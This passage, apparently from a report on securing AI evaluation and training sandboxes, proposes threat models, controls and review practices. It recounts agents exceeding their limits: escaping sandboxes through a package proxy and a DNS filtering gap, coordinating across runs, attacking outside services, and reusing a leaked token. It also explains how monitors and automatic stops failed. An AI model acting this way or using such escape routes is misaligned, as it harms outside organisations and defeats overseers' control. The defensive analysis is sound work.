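The possible targets come from a second formula, `S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)`, which divides a test setup `S` into eight components. `U` is the system under test, `E` is its environment, `B` is the sandbox boundary, and `C` is the range of inputs and disturbances testers can vary. `M` is the measurement, `I` is the means of intervening (such as stopping a run), `A` is the stored evidence, and `R` is the remaining risk.

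One threat is an escape through the package proxy. The actor `α` is the evaluated model. Its goal is a high score, its knowledge includes the fact that it can install packages, and it has administrative rights in its sandbox. The path `π` is server-side request forgery through the proxy. The violated boundary `B_viol` is the one between the sandbox and the internet. The target `X_target` is `B`, the isolation itself, and the impact `Y_impact` is an attack on an outside company.

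For the control record `V_ctrl`, the laboratory lists a firewall outside the proxy that permits connections only to named registries. It adds a log from the day of the run showing that the firewall blocked a test connection. It also notes a remaining risk that the model could misuse the registries.

The other four actors each get at least one entry of their own.

| Actor (`α`) | Path (`π`) and boundary (`B_viol`) | Target (`X_target`) and impact (`Y_impact`) | Control record (`V_ctrl`) |
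|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who wants to use the model | Missing authentication on the scheduler; internet to cluster | The model (`U`); unauthorised use | Login requirement; refused connection from outside; stolen staff logins remain a risk |
| Dataset author who wants the harness's keys | Code execution when a file loads; dataset to harness process | The measuring software (`M`); stolen keys | Data-only formats; test file that the loader rejected; flaws in the loader remain |
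| Vendor that makes a mistake | Misconfigured outbound access; exercise to internet | The isolation (`B`); attack on an outside company | Default-deny gateway; failed connections from every machine; later changes remain a risk |
| Insider who wants a better result | Misuse of valid write access; staff to log store | The evidence (`A`); a release with weak safeguards | Logs that nobody can edit; refused test edit; selective reporting remains |

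Singh and colleagues also say that, under their weakest-evidence rule, tampering creates false confidence only if it makes the weakest necessary piece of evidence look stronger. If the laboratory has good scores but poor evidence that its sandboxes were closed, an insider can't make a stronger claim look justified by inflating the scores. The insider would also have to hide the poor evidence of isolation. This only protects a laboratory that applies the rule, because a manager who reads only the headline score can still be misled by an inflated one.

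### What one permitted connection can reach

The laboratory's policy permits each sandbox to connect only to the package proxy. To see what the model could reach from there, the laboratory can draw its systems as points in a directed graph. An arrow from one system to another means that whoever controls the first can make the second act on what they send.

The arrows point in the direction of influence, which can be opposite to the direction of the connection. For example, the cluster connects to the image store to download an image, but the arrow runs from the store to the cluster because whoever controls the store chooses what the cluster runs.

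The graph has seven systems and eight arrows:

- sandbox → package proxy, which answers package requests
- package proxy → internet, where the proxy fetches packages
- package proxy → image store, which the proxy manages
- package proxy → cluster, which the proxy's service account can administer
- image store → cluster, which runs the stored images
- cluster → secrets store, which gives the cluster's machines their keys
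- secrets store → production system, which accepts those keys
- production system → internet, where the laboratory's customers are

To calculate the model's reach, we follow the arrows from the sandbox to other systems, then follow the arrows from those systems, until we find no new ones. The sandbox contacts only the proxy, but if the model compromises the proxy, it can also reach the internet, the image store and the cluster. The cluster leads to the secrets store, which leads to the production system, so the model can reach all six other systems.

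The laboratory can then remove one arrow at a time and recalculate.

| Arrow removed | Systems within reach | Shortest path to production | Shortest path to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| Proxy → cluster | 6 | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| Proxy → internet | 6 | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| Cluster → secrets store | 4 | None | 2 steps |

Even if the proxy loses its right to administer the cluster, the model can still gain that right by tampering with an image. Cutting the proxy off from the internet does not keep the model offline either, because the production system has its own connection. Both changes make an attack longer, which gives the laboratory more chances to detect it.

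Removing the arrow from the cluster to the secrets store protects the laboratory's production system but leaves other companies exposed. To protect those companies as well, the laboratory also has to remove the arrow from the proxy to the internet. The model can then reach only the proxy, the image store and the cluster.

A package proxy can work without a live internet connection. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can send package requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots, which are stored copies of a registry. A separate job that the sandboxes can't reach could update the copies. Researchers would sometimes find a package missing or out of date. The Beam report also acknowledges that some of the system's traffic still reaches outside services.

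### Controls for each path

The laboratory has more paths to production systems, both its own and other people's, than the graph shows. For each path, it needs a control that prevents the attack, a second control that works if the first fails, and a test.

| Path and boundary | Preventive control | Independent second control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared services: run to run, or sandbox to internet | Give each run its own read-only account on the proxy | Limit the proxy's outbound connections with a separate firewall | Try to leave a file for another run; try an unlisted address from the proxy's machine |
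| Credentials: sandbox to any service that accepts the key | Keep real keys outside the sandbox | Make keys expire with the run and work only for evaluation services | Reuse a finished run's key; try a live key on a production service |
| Image caches: run to image store | Pin every image to its digest | Let only a separate build account write to the store | Put a harmless altered image under a trusted name and check that the harness rejects it |
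| Host escape: sandbox to host | Run each sandbox in its own virtual machine | Keep useful keys off the host and restrict its network access | Run a test program on the host with full rights and record what it can reach |
| Continuous integration: research environment to build system | Keep build credentials out of the research environment | Require a separate signature before production accepts a release | Submit an unsigned test release from a research account |
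| Open internet: sandbox to internet | Block outbound connections by default | Add a cluster-level firewall that the sandbox platform cannot change | Try public addresses from every type of machine |
| Public registries: registry to sandbox, and sandbox to registry | Serve approved packages from a snapshot | Block uploads at the network gateway | Request an internal package name and check that no request leaves; attempt an upload to a test registry |
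| Vendor networks: exercise to internet | Require a gateway that blocks traffic by default | Have the laboratory monitor all successful public connections | Try public addresses from every machine and with every credential in the exercise |

The laboratory needs to test each control with the other switched off, in an environment that contains no model. If both controls are on and a connection fails, the laboratory learns only that at least one of them works.

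The second control is independent of the first only if no single mistake can disable both. Two firewalls that read the same settings file are therefore not independent. OpenAI now separates the network controls on its high-risk sandboxes from those on the surrounding cluster, and is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

Writing a second program from scratch may not be enough either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares many programs that AI agents wrote for the same task and finds that they do not fail independently. A laboratory that asks one coding agent to write both sets of firewall rules could plausibly get the same mistake twice, though the study did not examine firewall rules.

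Network rules need more detail than a list of permitted websites. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under a strict policy that blocks every domain outside a fixed list of 205 entries, including GitLab and the main Python and JavaScript registries. An agent may need to download from such sites, but it could also post to them. A firewall that sees only connections cannot distinguish downloading from posting. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending data to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to some address.

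The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) therefore checks the host, path and method of every request inside the encrypted connection, so it can permit a download and refuse an upload. Some environments need wider access during setup than the agent should have. In those environments the stricter policy takes effect before the agent's first command, so a connection test during setup would have tested the looser policy.

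Downloads can also give away answers. *Avalon-M1* notes that in a set of repair tasks in the Go programming language, the public package service offered later versions of the projects the model had to repair. Those versions could contain the solution. This is information disclosure across the boundary between a permitted registry and the sandbox, and a rule against uploads would not stop it.

A service that inspects encrypted requests can read any secrets in them, and it often serves many sandboxes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an outbound service that all sandboxes on a cluster share, and that records which sandbox made each request. Such a record would have helped OpenAI, whose shared credential made requests hard to trace. But the service also has internet access, so the laboratory has to add it to the graph and ask what a model could reach by compromising it.

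*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a proxy that holds the real API keys and adds one to a request only if the request matches an approved path and passes a content check. Each sandbox must also present its own random token, so one sandbox cannot pose as another. Code in the sandbox never sees the key, but it can still use the key for anything the proxy approves.

*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) warns that an attacker can register the name of a company's private package on a public registry, and that installation software may then fetch the public version. A snapshot of approved packages prevents this if the proxy never looks up a missing name on the public registry.

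The table's test for host escape assumes an escape has already happened, partly because stronger isolation is hard to test directly. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a benchmark of agents' ability to escape covers only ordinary containers, and no equivalent yet exists for engines such as Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

Some of the tests can run automatically before every attempt. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), each sandbox tries to contact three addresses where cloud machines can get information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. If it gets a response from any of them, the run fails immediately. The paper warns that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment". A program can ignore its proxy settings, so the network itself has to block every other route.

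*Permission Denied* uses a broader set of checks. Some attempt a forbidden operation directly, some try to get around the restriction, and some confirm that permitted operations still work. The last kind matters because a sandbox with a broken network would pass every blocking test, and engineers might then rush to loosen its rules to get the benchmark running. If a sandbox fails the checks, the system discards it and starts another.

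Tests before a run cannot detect a route that opens later, for instance through credentials the model finds during the exercise. The laboratory therefore also needs an alert for successful public connections during the run.

### The chance of an affected run

Anthropic provides figures for a rough estimate. Its July review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about 0.0043% of runs. If the fictional laboratory's runs had the same rate and were independent, the chance of at least one such event in 10,000 runs would be:

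`1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.35`

That is about 35%, but six events are too few for a precise rate. Even under these assumptions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 60%.

The six runs were not independent, however. Four were attempts at the same exercise, and all six took place in misconfigured evaluations that Irregular had built, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

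*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives limits on the chance of at least one event when runs depend on each other. This chance lies between `F`, the chance of an event in one run, and `N × F`, where `N` is the number of runs, with a maximum of 1. For this laboratory, it is 0.0043% if the same event always affects every run at once, and 43% if no two runs are ever affected together.

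The difference is easier to see when runs share a misconfiguration. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 accidentally has internet access, and each run in such a configuration has a 4.3% chance of attacking an outside system. The average is again 0.0043% per run. Both numbers are invented, though 4.3% is of the same order of magnitude as the rate at UK AISI, where agents exceeded the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs with internet access.

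| Separate configurations | Runs in each | Chance of at least one affected run | Expected number of affected runs in an open configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 35% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 9% | 4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 430 |

All three rows have the same expected total, 0.43 affected runs. Sharing a configuration makes an incident less likely but much larger when it happens. If the shared configuration turns out to be open, an attack somewhere in 10,000 runs is almost certain, so the 0.1% no longer applies.

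If the vendor built all 100 of the laboratory's exercises from one template with the same network settings, the laboratory in effect has a single configuration, and the middle row does not apply. The laboratory has to count configurations as well as runs, and find out which configurations share a template, a gateway or a credential. Counting configurations also makes prevention easier, since testing 100 network configurations takes engineers far less work than reading 10,000 transcripts.

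The 0.0043% figure is a share of the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic has not published how many of those runs actually had an open connection, and the rate among the ones that did could be much higher.

The July count is also out of date, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing the seven affected runs by that total would give a misleading rate, nearly 3,000 times lower.

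A laboratory could get better estimates of escape risk by measuring the model and the environment separately. Bouke writes the chance of an escape at each attempt as `e = a × b`, where `a` is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and `b` is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Halving either `a` or `b` therefore halves `e`. Training and clear instructions mainly reduce `a`, while isolation mainly reduces `b`.

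Bouke reviewed 22 incident reports and found open outbound access in 19 of them. The reports omit the number of blocked attempts, so they can't be used to estimate `b`. The laboratory could estimate `b` for its own tests if it recorded the blocked attempts in each run.

An estimate from evaluations of how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut does not apply to training. *Arctic-SWE* explains that an evaluation measures a fixed model, whereas in training the rate can rise because the model earns rewards for using the shortcut. Tightening the harness can correct a misleading score, but a model that has learned the shortcut needs retraining.

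### Unknown flaws and missing boundaries

No threat model can list a vulnerability that nobody has found. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities in the release notes for one version of Artifactory, the package proxy that OpenAI's agents attacked. The graph partly gets around this problem because it shows what a model could reach after the proxy fails, however it fails. But an unknown flaw can also connect two previously unconnected systems, and the graph would have no arrow between them.

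Controls can also miss traffic that takes another route. *ZitPit* (2026), which proposes checks on the software that agents download, states that its protection weakens if files arrive through browser downloads, alternative registries or local copies. Pinning one package's version may not help if that package fetches others later.

The laboratory's graph also lacks something more basic, a second sandbox, so it has no boundary between runs that messages like those on OpenAI's proxy could cross. Adding one, with an arrow to it from the proxy, would make the problem visible. The graph would still leave out people, such as the open-source maintainer whom an agent at UK AISI pressed to accept malicious code.

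The graph also treats each arrow as enough for an attack on its own. In the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview, a contractor's login and knowledge of Anthropic's naming conventions seem to have been useful only together. To represent that, the laboratory would have to first think of the combination and then mark those arrows as working only together.

Even an accurate graph goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a security gap. The laboratory can look for such gaps by comparing the graph with its network logs before each batch of runs. Any connection without a matching arrow means either the graph or the system is wrong. This check misses routes that nothing has used yet and routes that the laboratory doesn't log.

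## How organisations can bring evaluation systems into security review

A laboratory gains little from a threat model like the one above unless someone has to write it before a run starts and can delay the run if it reveals a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their procedures after July 2026, and an incident at OpenAI in September tested some of those changes.

Neither company has published a complete review process. The table combines steps they have taken with others inferred from the cases. The division of work is a proposal, and a small organisation could give several of these jobs to one person. A campaign here means a batch of runs that share a set-up.

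| Practice | Who does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of harnesses and supporting services | Infrastructure team, with one named owner for each system | Owner, credentials, services within reach, date of last review |
| Review trigger | Owner applies it, security team decides | Model version, missing safeguards, decision |
| Connectivity test before each campaign | Owner runs it, a second engineer checks the result | Log of every connection attempted |
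| Exceptions with an end date | Research lead asks, security lead approves | Reason, model, outsiders exposed, expiry date |
| Authority to stop a run | On-call responder | Times of the alert, the decision and the stop |
| One route for alerts | Incident team with security and alignment staff | One case file per incident |
| Conditions for restarting | Someone outside the team that wants the results | Signed list of conditions, with test results |

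### Listing systems and their owners

An inventory of evaluation systems has to include proxies, image stores, log stores and vendors' environments as well as benchmarks. In July, OpenAI had an index of its evaluations and could remove ExploitGym from it, but the agents had attacked a package proxy that many evaluations shared.

It should also cover the models. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the internal research model's family had been shut down by July 23, but then found another little-used version still running and shut it down on July 29.

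The infrastructure team should compile the list from cloud bills, scheduler records and network logs. If it only asks teams what they run, it will miss whatever they have forgotten. Anthropic's July review had a similar weakness, because it covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could have been online.

Researchers would have to register each new tool, which is a nuisance for anyone who writes several small scripts a week. A laboratory could reduce this work by registering a tool automatically when it first requests a credential. Unregistered tools would then have no credentials that could leak.

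At OpenAI, a named owner for the proxy would have been the obvious person to tell when a team saw agents using it as a message board in May. The owner could have closed the board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An inventory would not have revealed the unknown flaws in the proxy's software.

### Reviewing by capability and missing safeguards

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every tool-using training run or evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the same class as Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. A laboratory could also use the same capability threshold to decide which systems need security review.

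Anthropic's rules for outside testers depend on the kind of work and which safeguards are off. They apply in full when a partner runs cybersecurity evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Customers using models with safeguards are exempt. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to cause such incidents because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them thousands of times.

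The subject of a test is a poor guide by itself, though. The OpenAI agents that first misused the package proxy were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, and the agent in the September incident was doing a web search. A rule that covered only hacking exercises would have missed all three. A better rule would cover any run that gives tools to a model above the capability threshold, or to any model that lacks the released product's safeguards.

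A developer may not know how capable a new model is until after testing, and a model can improve during training. The cautious solution is to treat each new model as at least as capable as its predecessor. Under this trigger, UK AISI would have had to decide again about internet access before it tested Claude Mythos 5.

This rule would require review of more systems, but not of every run. The security team could approve a standard environment once, and researchers who stayed within it could start new campaigns without waiting. Researchers who needed an unusual connection or a new shared service would have to wait for review, since those requests most need a reviewer's time.

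### Testing the environment before a campaign

Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the interface the harness uses to reach the model, and the keys for that interface are kept outside the environment. Such a check would have exposed the direct internet connection in Irregular's chat-application exercise.

Partners should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and it runs without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox.

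A fixed list of connection tests can only try the routes an engineer has thought of, but a trial with the model may find others. Such a trial might have led OpenAI to the package proxy. A model that finds no route in a short trial may still find one somewhere in thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length. The trial takes staff time and computing power, whereas the connection tests can run automatically in minutes.

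Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken. A vendor that designs its own exercise can keep a working solution and replay it before each campaign. The replay would have caught a task that was broken from the start, but the harness would have had to keep checking the target during the run to catch the exercise in which the target machine shut down after 24 hours.

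The requirement that every task have a known solution is much harder to meet for a benchmark like ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved about a fifth of its tasks, and some of those may be impossible. If a laboratory dropped every task without a known solution, it would lose the ones most useful for measuring a very capable model. It could instead run those tasks in a separate campaign with tighter isolation and a smaller computing budget, and let the model give up without penalty.

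### Giving exceptions an end date

Some tests need a connection that the standard environment blocks. OpenAI decides case by case whether research workloads outside its high-risk category can fetch live web pages. When outside evaluators need internet access, Anthropic works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for cyber tests. None of the three has published a rule on when such an exception ends.

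An exception allowing internet access could apply only to a named model and expire when the evaluator switches to a more capable one, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. The network gateway should then close the connection automatically. UK AISI's decision to allow internet access dated from earlier generations of models, and a rule like this would have ended that access before July.

The request should also list the people outside the organisation whom a run could affect. A research lead who wants realistic results has a reason to underestimate the risk to these people, so someone else should approve the request.

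Researchers with long projects would have to apply for an exception more than once. They could also lose work if a connection closed during a run, so an exception should expire between campaigns where possible.

### Who may stop a run

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew which evaluation had caused the security alert and advised that it did not have to stop. The lack of a rule favouring a stop seems to have been a bigger problem than any lack of power to stop it.

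Under its August plan, OpenAI aims for its monitoring systems to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong.

If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause on June 27, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. On July 19, agents read OpenAI's secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a pause within 30 minutes would have prevented that.

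But staff would first have had to work out what to pause. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Such a tool would let responders stop every cybersecurity evaluation while they looked for the one responsible. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page.

Anthropic uses a classifier that looks in real time for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape or unexpectedly get internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than a 30-minute deadline, but it only works for behaviour that the classifier recognises.

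Both approaches will sometimes stop runs in which the model has done nothing wrong. In a hacking exercise, the classifier could also distort the score by stopping the most aggressive attempts and leaving the weaker ones to determine it. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs the classifier stopped, and could repeat those runs in a more isolated environment.

### Sending all alerts to one place

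The team that saw OpenAI's message board in May and the leaders who handled the compromised proxy in July knew different parts of what had happened. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned model behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff must escalate behaviour such as attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between runs and circumvention of another organisation's security controls.

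The plan will name the teams that must respond and the people who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected organisations or approve a restart. The coordination trigger would have covered the message board in May. In August, OpenAI said much of this procedure was still under development.

Anthropic's August post describes alerts to a human reviewer but no comparable company-wide procedure. The company's classifier and its later review of transcripts could produce evidence about the same run at different times, so Anthropic too needs one place to collect it.

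Researchers would have to report some behaviour that they used to fix as ordinary cheating, and most of it would turn out to be harmless. Basing severity levels on the boundary a model crossed can keep the security team from being overwhelmed by reports. If a model looks up an answer in a file it was allowed to read, researchers need to improve the task. If it writes to another run's workspace to get the answer, they should report it to the security team, even if the answer was useless.

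### September 20: a test of OpenAI's repairs

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to find information about a person who had published a blog post. OpenAI had given the agent a stored copy of the web to search and meant to keep the agent off the live internet. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tested its network access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

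Incomplete outbound filtering let the agent reach the internet from the training environment. As in July, a control blocked the agent's direct connection, but it could still get out through a supporting service. OpenAI's August plan had prohibited high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly. It is unclear from OpenAI's public account whether this search task counted as high-risk. If it did, the control failed; otherwise, the high-risk category was too narrow.

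Monitoring worked much better than it had in July, when OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. This time, monitoring detected the activity about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a reviewer started looking at it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

The response was slower. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether staff should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe, that was five times the 30 minutes its rule allows.

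The failed automatic stop may have been worse than no automatic stop, because staff could assume the run did not need to end if it was still going. Responders should test the stop mechanism before each campaign, just as they test the network. They also need a rule that a person ends the run if the automatic stop has not done so within a few minutes.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counted this as the company's second sandbox escape in three months, but OpenAI's analysis found more cases. Mediafax reports that other agents had reached outside services through the same DNS infrastructure, and that monitoring had not always assigned these cases the expected severity. Some assessments had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not escaped, although its requests had reached outside services.

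OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although Business Standard quotes it as saying that the model's training had already correctly penalised this behaviour. Penalising such behaviour in training may make it rarer, but a laboratory still has to block the connection.

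### Conditions for restarting

In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after fixing the flaws it knew about, and agents soon reached the internet again. In September, it decided to restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further red-teaming.

The second condition made a large difference. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired environment, and they found unknown vulnerabilities in open-source components as well as misconfigured services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across isolation boundaries. If OpenAI had closed only the DNS gap, it would have restarted training with these routes still open.

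One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security vulnerability, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI contacted them. Until then, a laboratory that had installed every released update would still have had the flaw.

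OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the incident. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a new approach based on an offline environment and several layers of isolation. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), all reinforcement learning for OpenAI's frontier models now uses stored web content, although the data centres keep some outside connections to run and monitor experiments. Continuous security testing is now also one of the criteria for authorising new training.

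The repairs that OpenAI announced in August had not closed every route to the internet by late September. OpenAI put the October version through a much harder test, but it used its own models. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

Organisations can also decide when to restart each system separately. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked workloads one by one. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by August 31, while some high-risk environments waited for a manual review and others for an updated classifier. This approach lets low-risk research continue, but someone has to ensure that workloads that passed their checks don't depend on a service that is still unsafe.

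The person who approves a restart should not be responsible for the delayed research. They should sign a record of the fault, the repair, a test that tried and failed to break the repair, and any model that might have learned from the earlier access. OpenAI's July restart would have failed on the last point, because the research model had trained while the first message board was open.

### Done, planned and checked

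Each laboratory's plan reflects its own incidents. OpenAI's gives more detail on incident response inside the company, and Anthropic's gives more on outside testers.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Done: frontier reinforcement learning uses an offline environment | Done: default rule for cyber evaluations, inside the company and at partners |
| Stronger sandboxes | Done, with further repairs after September 20 | Done for high-risk internal cyber evaluations |
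| Attempts to break the sandbox | Done before the October restart, now continuous | In progress inside the company, required of partners |
| Automatic stop | Failed on September 20, improved before the restart | Done for internal cyber evaluations; some training environments awaited an update in August |
| Tool to halt evaluations company-wide | Planned in August | Not described in August |
| Joint procedure for security and alignment | Partly in place in August | Not described in August |
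| Block on staff running agents with weaker controls | Not described in August | Planned in August |

Almost all of this comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research published a summary on October 22 of a pilot review at OpenAI, for which each had sent one researcher to the company between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system*, the two organisations found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

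The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood by July 21, before most of the repairs. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers were not free to disclose what it had removed. They had unusually deep access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, so the review is good evidence that the system had flaws, but it can't show whether OpenAI's later changes work.

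The investigation that METR and Redwood published in August concentrated on how the agents behaved, so it does not fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only July 7 to July 13, a shorter period than METR gives. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly assessed the decisions its responders made in June. Anthropic's changes have not yet had an outside check either, since METR had not reported on Anthropic's incidents by early November.

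### What to put in a vendor's contract

A laboratory can instruct its own staff to follow these practices, but it has to write them into its contracts with evaluation vendors. Anthropic's conditions for partners are the most detailed published starting point for such contracts.

The contract should first include a written scope listing the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants every prompt to include the same information, written as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" remains a valid rule, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead a model to think that real systems are simulated. The vendor can then configure the network from the same text that the model receives, which would have exposed the mismatch between Anthropic's prompts and Irregular's environments.

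A test with internet access needs a more detailed written scope. UK AISI's agents were allowed online, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use that access. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The scope could forbid using credentials that the exercise did not supply, though the evaluator would still need a technical control in case the model ignored the rule.

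Both parties should also test the environment. If the vendor tests the network and the laboratory only reads the result, the laboratory has to trust that the vendor tested the right machines. The laboratory should run its own connection test from inside the exercise and give the vendor the log. The vendor should likewise test whatever the laboratory supplies, including any command that lets the model give up, and share the log. Such a test would probably have caught Anthropic's faulty command before the January incident.

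For every run, the vendor should keep a configuration record with the network rules, the prompt, the model and image versions, and the date someone last checked that the fictional company names were free. If someone later finds a fault, the vendor can identify the affected runs without searching millions of transcripts. The records take up much less space than the transcripts, but they may reveal details of an unreleased model, so each customer's records need separate storage.

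Finally, the laboratory needs the right to examine old runs when it learns of a new kind of failure. OpenAI carried out a retrospective review and, by late October, had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's published conditions include scope, validation and real-time monitoring, but not configuration records or retrospective review.

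The contract should set a deadline for notifying other customers and anyone the run affected. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI took longer to report a case of its own. An agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on June 18, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident on August 11 and informed the Australian government on September 10. Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data, but the portal's operators needed to know about the weakness well before anyone could confirm that.

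### Whether audit duties reach the harness

Existing duties cover some evaluation systems but do not clearly require anyone to audit them. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should protect those models from theft and unauthorised access throughout their life. That aim covers a harness with access to an unreleased model. A vendor's exercise that contains no model weights fits less well, even if a model could attack outsiders from it. The code's provisions on serious incidents may apply to such an attack, but only after it has happened.

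Transformer reported that Illinois' SB 315 and other state laws require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks but set no minimum standard. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but not a catastrophe, so a developer could fully describe how it manages catastrophic risks and hardly mention its benchmark software. An audit that compares the company's conduct with that description will cover no more than the description does.

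The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors at six technology companies, but it is voluntary. Its value for evaluation systems will probably depend on which systems each company shows its auditor.

A laboratory could add the evaluation cluster, its package proxy and its vendors' environments to the scope of its SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit without waiting for a clearer duty to do so. The auditor could pick a past campaign and ask who owned it, how its connections were tested and whether any exceptions were made, then watch staff stop a harmless run. Watching a run being stopped would have been the most useful step at OpenAI, because its written plans did not show that the automatic stop would fail.

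### The cost of slower safety tests

Heavier review could make AI less safe if it delays the tests that reveal what a model can do. Irregular often completes a job within three days, so a two-week security review would last several times as long as the test. A laboratory with a fixed release date might then test less. Small vendors and academic groups might give up pre-release testing because they cannot afford real-time monitoring or a second sandbox, which would leave developers with fewer outside critics.

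OpenAI writes that its stricter standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". While Anthropic and UK AISI had paused their riskiest cyber evaluations, they learned less about the models those evaluations were designed to test.

But those pauses followed incidents, and they lasted much longer than a connection test. UK AISI stopped its highest-risk tests in late July and was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until the start of October. A check that postponed the July campaign by a week would have disrupted its work far less. A laboratory also cannot rely on a score from a poorly isolated run in which agents shared answers or took over one another's targets.

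The objection is strongest when a test is urgent, for example because a model has unexpectedly shown a dangerous ability during training. A laboratory should keep an approved offline environment ready so that urgent tests can begin the same day without a new review. If researchers need something that environment lacks, security staff could have two working days to decide whether to allow it, and the first tests could run offline in the meantime. The laboratory could also lend the environment to outside testers who cannot afford to build their own.

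The laboratory also has some choice over who bears the delay from a review. A three-day review takes three days from the testers if the release date stays fixed, but the laboratory can postpone the release by three days so that the delay falls on the company that wants to sell the model.
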